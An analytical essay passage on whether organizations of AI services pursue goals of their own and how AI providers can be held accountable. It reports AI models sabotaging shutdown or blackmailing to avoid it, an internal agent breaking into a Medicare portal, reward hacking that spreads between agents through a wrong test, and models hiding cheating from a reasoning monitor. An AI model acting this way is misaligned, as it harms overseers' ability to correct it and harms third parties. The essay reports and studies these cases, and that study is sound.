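One large model that did everything itself would avoid many of these problems. It wouldn't need 100 services to be available at once, and it would have no layers in which retries could multiply. If it were available 99.9 percent of the time, it would be down for about nine hours a year, while a request that needs 100 independent services, each with that same availability, would fail 9.5 percent of the time without retries.

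But if the single model failed, everything that depended on it would stop. In a collection of services, those that don't need the failed one can keep working, as Amazon's running servers did. This advantage disappears if all the services use the same model from the same supplier. An outage at the supplier would then stop them all, and an error in a new version could reach them all on the same day.

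During Microsoft's outage, Teams and several other products recovered by moving to different gateways, but Exchange Online had no other gateway to use. An orchestrator that can switch between suppliers' models could recover in a similar way. However, if two suppliers can each handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 800, the failure of one would send all 1,600 to the other. Both would have to run at half capacity or less for either to replace the other completely. Otherwise, their customers would have to agree in advance which work can wait.

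## Do organizations made of limited members pursue goals of their own?

A retry storm keeps itself going although nobody built the system to do that. But it ends once engineers block the retries, because nothing in the system searches for another way to continue. When a government office faces closure, by contrast, its staff may find it a new task, its suppliers may lobby for it, and its clients may write to the newspapers. If an organization keeps reaching the same result by whatever means are available, it makes sense to say that it has a goal, even if no charter mentions the goal and no employee would call it their own.

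This is a problem for the services model because a collection of AI services may work toward something nobody asked for, even if every service in it is bounded.

### Rational parts without a rational whole

In section 6 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues against the common assumption that a system of rational AI agents amounts to one large agent. He starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Drexler accepts that a good AI service might meet these conditions, but points out that they require little. A system that does nothing or acts only once also meets them.

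He then argues that a system made of rational agents need not be rational itself, since there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities. Suppose three services vote on which of three suppliers to use. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the group has no utility function, although each member has one.

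Drexler also notes that a client can consult one service or its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one agent. He thinks designers can prevent services from colluding, for example by using fixed functions that can't negotiate or adapt to one another.

The argument shows only that a system of agents doesn't have to act as one agent, and Drexler acknowledges that it still might. He expects services to routinely interact in unintended and perverse ways, and he warns in section 14 that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behavior. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and he recommends studying such systems both as engineering designs and as possible agents.

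Pricing software gives an early example of the problem. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite similar evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use such software in 2017. Two stations whose programs are each designed to raise profits can act like a cartel, even if neither owner wanted one. Unlike the fixed functions Drexler has in mind, these programs learn from results, but many useful services will probably do so too.

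### The bureau that spends all it can justify

Economists have a well-known theory of how a public body comes to pursue a goal its founders did not have. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to maximize its budget. Salary, reputation, power and the ease of making changes all tend to rise with the budget, so he thought even a public-spirited official would want a larger one. In his model, the bureau offers the legislature a total output for a total budget, and the legislature accepts any offer worth at least its price.

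In a simple version, the public's benefit from an output of Q is

aQ − bQ²

where a and b are positive constants, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs c. The public gains most when the benefit minus the cost, (a − c)Q − bQ², is as large as possible, which happens at

Q = (a − c) / 2b

The bureau keeps expanding until its budget, which equals the whole benefit, only just covers its costs. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ gives

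Q = (a − c) / b

which is twice as much.

Suppose a bureau inspects restaurants. Each inspection costs 100, and Q inspections are worth 150Q − 0.5Q² in total. The public gains most from 50 inspections, which are worth 6,250 and cost 5,000, for a gain of 1,250. The bureau carries out 100, which are worth 10,000 and cost 10,000, leaving no gain. The last inspection costs 100 and is worth only about 50, but the legislature never sees a separate price for it.

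The output doubles only if a is no more than 2c. If the cost of an inspection falls to 60, the best number of inspections is 90, and the formula for the bureau gives 180. But the benefit peaks at 150 inspections, and so does the budget the bureau can justify. The bureau therefore stops at 150, with a budget of 11,250 and necessary costs of 9,000. It has an incentive to spend the remaining 2,250 rather than reveal that it isn't needed.

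The theory quickly drew objections. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that a large budget is of little use to managers if they have to spend all of it on inspections, and that managers care about the discretionary part left after necessary costs. If the head of the first bureau wanted only that part, the bureau would carry out 50 inspections, the right number, and spend the public's gain of 1,250 on pleasant offices and extra staff. A head who also wanted a large total budget would choose a number between 50 and 100. Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, named Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had influenced him most.

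Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist, doubted that senior officials want large budgets. Most of a big budget goes to routine work or passes through to other bodies, while senior officials bear the risks of managing it. He thought they would prefer a small, elite office with interesting work close to political power, and would hand routine tasks to contractors or separate agencies. Niskanen predicted the opposite, although he also started from self-interested officials.

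Miller and Moe questioned the assumption that the legislature is passive. If the legislature can bargain, a bureau that wants the largest possible budget doesn't necessarily produce too much. In their model, the growth of government depends mainly on how the legislature organizes itself and supervises the bureau.

The evidence for budget maximizing is not strong. Julie Dolan surveyed senior US officials and the public in 1996 and 1997, according to Government Executive (2002). On 13 of 15 programs, the officials wanted less spending than the public did. 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the officials. Health officials were also less keen than the public to spend more on health care, even though it was their own department's work. But survey answers are not budget requests, and Dolan acknowledged that the officials knew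 much better what the government already spent.

Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth in government. Niskanen's explanation could help explain the rest, but so could many others. Niskanen (1996) later called his original book's approach clearly incomplete.

Even if the theory were right, it would describe the goal of someone in the organization. The head of the bureau wants growth, and the bureau's structure lets the head get it. A harder case for the services model is an organization that keeps moving in a direction none of its members chose.

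### Agencies and charities that outlive their purpose

The usual example of a goal that organizations pursue for themselves is survival. Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), compared the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies on his 1923 list, 148 (about 85 percent) still existed in 1973, so only about one agency in 300 closed each year.

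David Lewis reached a very different figure in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62 percent of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

Much of the difference comes from how they counted. Kaufman compared 1923 with 1973, so his survival rate left out any agency that opened and closed between those dates, such as the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men from 1933 to 1942. Suppose a government starts with 100 agencies, of which 85 survive, and creates and closes 200 others between the two dates. Kaufman's method would show 85 percent surviving, although 215 of the 300 agencies have closed. The agencies on his first list had also already survived their early years. Lewis counted from each agency's creation and included agencies outside the departments, many of which had weaker legal protection.

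Lewis also found that agencies are more likely to end after their creators' political opponents come to power. So public agencies don't seem to be generally able to keep themselves alive, though those with an established place and steady support can last a very long time.

The March of Dimes shows how an organization can survive the loss of its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955 and soon made polio rare in the United States. The foundation still had a national network of volunteers and a very effective way of raising money, and in 1958 it took up birth defects. It later concentrated on premature birth.

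The leaders made that choice openly, and it may well have been a good one. But a tendency to survive can also arise without anyone intending it, for example through selection. Some charities close when their work is done and others find new work, so the old charities that still exist are mostly ones that found new work, whatever their founders wanted.

Employees' career interests are another cause. An employee who proposes a new project may only want to keep an interesting job and stay in the same town. If hundreds of employees do this, the organization will have new purposes available whenever an old one ends.

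Organizations also keep rules after the reasons for them are gone. Suppose a company starts requiring a third signature on large orders after a fraud, and the people who remember the fraud retire. Signing takes each manager a minute, but a manager who dropped the requirement would be blamed for the next fraud. So the requirement stays, and the company keeps guarding against a danger that may no longer exist.

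### A decision that every member opposes

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are literally agents. In their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be, and can act on both. A group can meet this definition if it has a procedure for reaching consistent views. List and Pettit show that such a procedure can't always follow the majority.

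For example, the insurer might pay a claim only if the policy was in force, the damage was sudden and the amount is correct. Three reviewers each doubt a different condition.

| | Policy in force? | Damage sudden? | Amount correct? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

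Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three conditions and a majority still refuses to pay. If the insurer counts only the votes on the conditions, it pays a claim that every reviewer would have refused. If it counts only the votes on payment, it refuses the claim but can't tell the customer which condition was not met.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. To stay consistent, a group therefore has to let its answers to some questions override its members' views on others. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question can't simply be inferred from its members' views on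 the same question.

The result applies directly to panels of AI services. Testing each reviewer on whole claims would not have revealed that the panel would pay this one. The contradiction arises only when reviewers disagree, so it should be rarer among copies of one model than among the varied services that Drexler recommends. But the insurer chose the voting procedure and can change it. A surprising decision does not show that the panel has a goal it would defend against the people who set it up.

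### Markets without a planner

A market has no procedure for forming a common view, so it is not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Some researchers worry that a market could still move steadily toward a result nobody wants, because competition determines which firms and machines spread.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch described a scenario he called the production web. Companies start using AI to do the work of managers, and those that automate most grow fastest. Automated companies increasingly trade materials, machines and computing with one another. Their boards see excellent financial results but can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people, and regulators can't keep up. Production eventually uses up resources people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland. Each company does roughly what its owners asked, so correcting any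 single company would not prevent the outcome.

Critch's scenario is a story that depends on customers, voters and courts all failing to intervene. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues suggest why they might. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power. A government funded by taxes on a few automated companies might be less responsive to its citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue are now.

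Ely and Szentes (2024) formally model a similar worry in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms use machines whose software controls how they divide their output. The first h units go to making new machines with the same software, and the rest become goods for people. In a steady, efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement, so h is 1. If a small software error raised h to 1.01 and nothing stopped the machines that carried it, they would go from one in a million to half of all machines in about 1,400 generations.

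If buyers could read the software exactly, low prices for the faulty machines would stop their spread. In reality, buyers see only imperfect signals of how a machine performs. Small errors are then very hard to stop, because as errors get smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in copying. For example, a 1 percent error might give a machine a 1 percent advantage and a 2 percent penalty, so it dies out. An error a tenth as large would have a tenth of the advantage (0.1 percent) but only a hundredth of the penalty (0.02 percent), so it spreads. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines, and people consume nothing.

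The result holds however accurate the signals are, as long as they are not perfect. But the machines in the model pass their own software on to the machines they build. A developer today instead installs every copy from a master version and can correct an error in all of them at once. Nobody in the model can recall or ban a machine. The model also gives no reason to expect the process to be fast.

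*The Selfish Machine* objects more generally that the people who decide which AI systems spread can select for docility and obedience, much as breeders do with animals, so even a ruthless market need not favor selfish systems. It agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when such selection by people would work. Helping people takes resources that an AI lineage could have used to copy itself, and if everyone benefits from the help, competing lineages benefit too. The helpful lineage therefore needs an advantage of its own. It can get one when copies that share the same software and hardware fail together and people choose which systems to restore. If people tend to restore the systems that have served them well, a helpful lineage is more likely to survive such a failure.

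The insurance stops working if people can't tell accurately enough which systems were helpful, or if AI systems can restore themselves. Judging the systems also takes effort that benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. If the judging is poor, harsh penalties can favor systems that only look helpful.

### How strongly do firms optimize?

There are good reasons to doubt that companies maximize anything very strongly, although people sometimes draw on these arguments to describe companies as a kind of existing, profit-maximizing superintelligence.

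Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a company as a coalition whose members want different things. Factory managers want long, steady production runs, while salespeople want to promise customers whatever they ask for. Companies often deal with such conflicts by attending to one goal at a time, without reconciling them. A company like this resembles the three services voting on suppliers more than it resembles a single agent with a utility function.

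Selection among companies is also weak. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Companies differ and grow at different rates, but they are bad at passing on what makes them successful. *What fully automated firms will look like* quotes Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporation of fifty years ago has not filled the economy with its descendants because corporations consist of people and so "cannot replicate themselves". Restaurant chains are a partial exception because they can copy a menu and a training manual, though not their best manager.

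Companies also face outside control. AT&T was one of the largest companies in the world, but it could not prevent the US government from breaking it up in 1984. Customers, lenders and courts impose smaller limits every day.

A company can do sustained harm without being a strong optimizer. American tobacco companies defended their sales for decades with advertising, lobbying and research meant to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They had internal conflicts and could not copy themselves, but their managers, their shareholders and the farmers who supplied them all gained from selling cigarettes, which was enough to keep the effort going.

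### Experiments with organizations of AI agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, gave AI organizations and single agents the same 12 tasks, each with a conflict between a business goal and ethics. Ten were requests to a consulting firm, based on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had achieved by discriminating among borrowers. The other two were for a software team. One task involved recommending news articles from a collection in which false stories got more views, and the other involved deciding which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment was expensive.

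With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. People rated 74 of the consulting proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing where they came from. The single agent's proposals averaged 0.72 and the organizations' averaged 0.38. Single agents refused more requests, but refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the gap an AI grader found. The organizations' structure made little difference across 90 variations.

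Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the records of the agents' work. An agent given a narrow task, such as a financial projection, tended not to consider ethics, whereas an agent given the whole problem always did. Agents who raised concerns often got no reply, and other agents then left them off later emails. In one software run, an agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation even though it had written a more balanced method.

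The client supplied the goal, so the organizations did not invent one, though they lost some of the restraint that their members would have shown alone. But the emails are a small example of selection inside an organization. No agent set out to remove ethics from the proposal. The objectors had stopped exchanging messages, and the agents who continued produced the final version.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at about 0.142 in the news task, where single agents and organizations became more careful by the same amount. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both arrangements, and organizations of GPT-5-mini often failed at basic tasks such as formatting an email. Organizations therefore don't always lose restraint, but a developer can't rule out the loss by testing agents one at a time.

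Behavior between organizations can also differ from what tests of a single agent would suggest. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, which traded with one another for 90 simulated days. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that proposed it and its trading partner.

### Which causes would AI services share?

AI services have no pensions or mortgages, so they would lack the most obvious reason people have to keep an organization alive. They would also lack most of the motives of Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureaucrat. But the company that sells a service still earns more when customers use it more. If the company trains an orchestrator on the number of tasks completed, the orchestrator may learn to divide work into more tasks than necessary, much like the bureau with its extra inspections.

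Training might also give an AI system a tendency to resist being shut down, even though it has no career to protect. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Both models were acting as agents in artificial situations. A translation service that finishes with each document has much less reason or opportunity to behave this way.

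The bureau's other advantage was that the legislature didn't know its costs. An operator of AI services can measure the computing each service uses and send the same job to a rival for comparison. This should make padding much easier to detect than in a government office, provided the rival is independent.

Outdated rules seem likely to remain in AI services. An instruction that someone added to an orchestrator's prompt after a mistake can stay there for years, and AI copies will follow it more faithfully than employees would. But an AI service could also review ten thousand such rules in an afternoon and list those whose reasons no longer apply, which few human organizations ever do.

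Selection would probably become stronger. Patel argues that AI firms could copy whole teams along with their skills and ways of working, which Gwern says human firms can't do. Even if a bounded service keeps no memory between tasks, its operator still decides which version to copy. If operators keep the versions that bring in the most work, services may come to encourage dependence on themselves, whether or not any of them plans to.

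Conflict inside an automated firm would probably weaken. Patel expects copies of one AI executive to have no interests that differ from the company's, so a very large company could follow a single plan. He also expects a worse conflict between these managers, who would know almost everything about the company, and its shareholders, who would know no more than they do today. Both changes would make an automated company a stronger optimizer than any human one, and outsiders would have to do more to control it. Shareholders and regulators could use their own AI services to examine the company, but they would need access to records kept by the managers.

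## What makes specialists answerable, and does it work for AI services?

Access to a company's records lets outsiders find out what went wrong, but the company has little reason to change unless someone then faces consequences. Clients of human specialists have the same problem. The pump manufacturer can't judge the Finnish in its manual, so it needs the translation agency to face consequences for bad work. If the translation turns out to be poor, the manufacturer can sue the agency or warn other customers. In professions such as medicine and law, a client can also ask a licensing body to stop someone from practicing.

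### Someone to sue, with money to pay

Liability gives people a reason to be careful if a victim can identify who caused the harm, prove it and collect damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examined what happens when whoever caused the harm can't pay in full. However much harm a company causes, liability can't cost it more than its assets.

Suppose a small company's service has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and spending $100,000 a year on checks would cut the chance to 1 percent. The checks would prevent an average of $400,000 of harm a year, four times their cost. But if the company owns only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, so the checks would save it an average of only $40,000 a year and it is better off skipping them. Shavell pointed out that such a company also has too little reason to buy liability insurance,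 which would mostly cover losses it would never have paid.

Governments can make insurance compulsory. A fair premium for full cover would be $500,000 a year without the checks and $100,000 with them, so the company would save money by doing them. But this works only if the insurer can see whether the company does the checks. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful because its own $1 million is now safe.

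### What future business is worth

Many broken promises are too small or too hard to prove for a lawsuit. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), explained why sellers often keep such promises anyway. A seller who cheats gains once and then loses customers. Honesty pays if

π / r > G

where π is the yearly profit that comes from being trusted, r is the interest rate and G is the one-time gain from cheating.

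If an agency earns $50,000 a year above its costs and the interest rate is 10 percent, its future profit is worth $500,000 today. Secretly dropping its second reader would save $200,000 before clients noticed, so the agency keeps the reader. If competition cut the yearly profit to $10,000, the future profit would be worth only $100,000, and cheating would pay. In Klein and Leffler's account, customers have to pay more than the cost of good work to make honesty worthwhile. That premium could be hard to sustain for AI services, because easy copying should push prices down toward costs.

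A reputation also needs a name that lasts. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that if anyone in an online market can get a new name for free, people have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, since a newcomer may be a cheat with a fresh account. A deposit can help. If cheating brings in $100 and a cheat forfeits a deposit of $150, cheating loses money, but honest newcomers who can't spare $150 stay out. Friedman and Resnick also considered having a trusted body issue each person only one name.

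An operator can start a thousand copies of a model under a thousand new names in minutes. A supplier can also keep a trusted name but switch to a cheaper model without telling customers. Customers therefore need to know which company is responsible for a service and which model version it runs.

### Do licenses raise quality?

A license keeps some people out of a trade and gives those who get in a license they can lose. Screening applicants requires a test that predicts how they will behave at work, and the threat of losing a license works only if the licensing body is willing to revoke it.

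The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from different states and found that stricter licensing of dentists raised prices but didn't improve dental health. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020) that customers hiring people for home improvements paid much more attention to reviews and prices than to licenses, and were no more satisfied in states with stricter rules.

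On the other hand, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Mark Anderson and colleagues, found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among American mothers by roughly 7 percent. The results may differ because some midwives then had almost no training, so even a basic requirement could exclude dangerous ones. Making a long dental education slightly harder to finish excludes fewer bad dentists. Users of AI services may at first resemble the midwives' patients, because anyone can offer an AI service for almost any job.

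### Who can answer for an AI agent?

A model has no money to pay a fine and loses no income if a customer dismisses it. But the developer that trained it, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it instructions can all pay. Hadfield and Koh point out that governments created legal identity. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and a modern firm has to register before it can sue or be sued. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025, AI agents had no comparable system.

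One solution would be to register every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty with this, because legal systems seldom hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. An employer usually answers only for what an employee does within the job. Suppose someone tells an agent to make $1 million and it sells counterfeit shoes. The user never mentioned shoes, and the developer didn't choose the task, so determining which of them is liable would require new rules.

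Another solution is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with corporations. Victims could sue the agent itself, and a court could seize assets held in its name. But owners could use this to recreate Shavell's problem deliberately. An owner who gives an agent $10,000 risks only $10,000, even if the agent can do millions of dollars of harm. The law would therefore have to require minimum assets or insurance, and either requirement would work mainly through its effect on the owner.

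Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's bad record should last. A permanent blacklist seems harsh for an agent that broke a contract by accident, and it may mislead customers once the developer has fixed the fault. But if owners can erase records, customers have little reason to trust them.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company's agent calls another company's service. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish the interface boundary, where users ask for work and an agent routes it, from the accountability boundary, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result and answers for it. The interface boundary can move to another company without the accountability boundary moving too. For example, a lawyer who files a brief remains responsible for it even if an outside service has checked every citation correctly.

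Hydari and Muzaffar predict that companies will buy a service from outside if its results are cheap to check and responsibility can pass to the supplier, and will otherwise keep control of the evidence and the final approval. An insurer might buy software that reads claim forms but decide the claims itself. Over time, certification and insurance can lead companies to buy more services from outside by making responsibility easier to transfer. The theory seems sensible, but Hydari and Muzaffar support it with illustrations, not data.

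They also warn about "rule debt". When an employee types a rule into an agent's prompt, such as which claims to pass to a person, that rule may have no owner, tests or record of changes. The insurer still has to answer for the decisions, even if nobody can find the rule behind them.

### One wrong sentence in a pump manual

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent sends its manual to a translation service, which a small company runs on a model rented from a large developer. The original instruction is to close a valve before servicing the pump, but the service translates "close" as "open" in the Finnish version. A technician in Finland suffers burns that cost €400,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

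The EU's revised product liability rules are due to apply to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and wrong instructions can make a product defective. The technician can therefore claim from the manufacturer without working out which AI system made the mistake. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

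The manufacturer may then try to recover the money. But the translation company's terms limit its liability to the €40 it charged, and even without that limit it could pay only the €50,000 it owns. The developer's terms exclude such losses altogether. The technician gets the money, but the manufacturer bears almost all the cost of a mistake in someone else's service.

This result may be acceptable, since the manufacturer chose the supplier and could have paid a Finnish engineer €500 to read the safety warnings. It now has a good reason to do that, or to insist on a supplier with insurance. The translation company has much less reason to improve, unless customers like the manufacturer demand it.

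The new rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. If an insurer's AI wrongly refused a claim, the customer would have to rely on other laws.

### A breach that took twelve weeks to report

Liability, reputation and licensing depend on someone finding out about the harm. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents the government released to parliament.

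| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the weakness is real |

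OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government was also slow and took nine days after the email to inform the prime minister's office.

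OpenAI was easy to identify and could afford to pay damages. It also had records of what the agent did, but even complete records don't help a victim who doesn't know there is anything to look for. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed the breach for almost eight weeks, and the Australian agency couldn't look at OpenAI's logs. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs.

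A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. European companies usually have 72 hours to tell a regulator after they discover a leak of personal data. A similar deadline would have cut about four weeks from Australia's wait, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach. To find breaches sooner, a company has to monitor its agents while they work.

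### Rules, insurance and registries at the end of 2026

The revised European product rules might not have helped a similar victim in Europe, because they cover products on the market and this agent was internal. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law for harm caused by someone's fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove what caused the harm, but the Commission announced in 2025 that it was dropping the proposal.

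The recent incidents have revived that debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, thinks the existing AI Act is enough. Since August 2, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But fines go to public budgets, so they don't compensate victims.

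American proposals differ on who should pay. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Medicare breach fits that description quite well. The bill would also require incident reports and include civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

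Another draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they train and test their models, though VentureBeat reports that doctors and lawyers who use AI would stay liable to their clients. None of these proposals is law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that states were shifting from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

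Insurers have begun both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Armilla, a specialist company, began offering cover for losses from faulty AI tools through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A new model has no claims history to base a price on, and one bad update could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. But an insurer can test a model before covering it, and could then set premiums that reflect the precautions taken.

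Companies also run private schemes for identifying agents. Microsoft lets companies give their agents identities in the same directory as their employees, and Visa has a system that helps shops recognize approved shopping agents. A shop can use such a scheme to refuse an unknown agent. Contracts and the law still determine whether anyone pays when a known agent causes harm.

### Testing an AI prescriber

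AI services have some advantages in accountability. An operator can record every request, tool call and answer, whereas a doctor's notes are selective and written partly from memory. An inspector can also test a model on the same case a thousand times and repeat the test after every update, while most professionals take their licensing exams only once.

A regulator could use these advantages to give an AI something like a probationary license. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe from a short list of acne creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review decisions after the AI made them, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

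These stages would probably reveal common mistakes but could miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37 percent chance of no mistakes among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1 percent chance of none among the first 500. If it made one with only one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95 percent chance of none among the first 500. The short list of treatments limits the damage from mistakes too rare for the early reviews to catch. The state could also withdraw permission from every copy at once, which would be far quicker than dealing with doctors one by one.

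Such tests predict behavior only if the AI later works under similar conditions. An AI that passes a test alone may behave differently once it can see what other agents do.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, if the program was supposed to add two numbers, a test might require it to return 5 for 2 and 2. The instructions banned writing code to fit particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. A cheating agent could pass by writing code that returned 5 for 2 and 2 but added all other numbers correctly.

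Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, which an automatic system labeled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the teams, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

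Rejecting the cheat often failed to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheat in the record also cheated. Another experiment added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized its author. News of a punishment is supposed to deter other people, but here it reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

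Vaid's explanation is that acceptance acts as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. This fits the large effect of the labels. But the record also gave agents working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, so even a rejected cheat was a useful example. When a professional body expels an accountant for fraud, it doesn't normally show other members how to commit it. Keeping rejected cheats out of the record might therefore help, though Vaid didn't test this.

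Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it. In a separate test with one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who had started with an empty record. But the 70 percent rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

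The experiments all used programming tasks with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. Results also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer who can train that behavior into a model can give it to every copy, while a profession has to persuade its members one at a time.

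Training against cheating can also teach models to hide it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor judged free of cheating. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning. Because such a correction would also reach every copy of a model, a developer should first test it on teams of agents that can see a way to cheat, and check the code they submit as well as their written reasoning.
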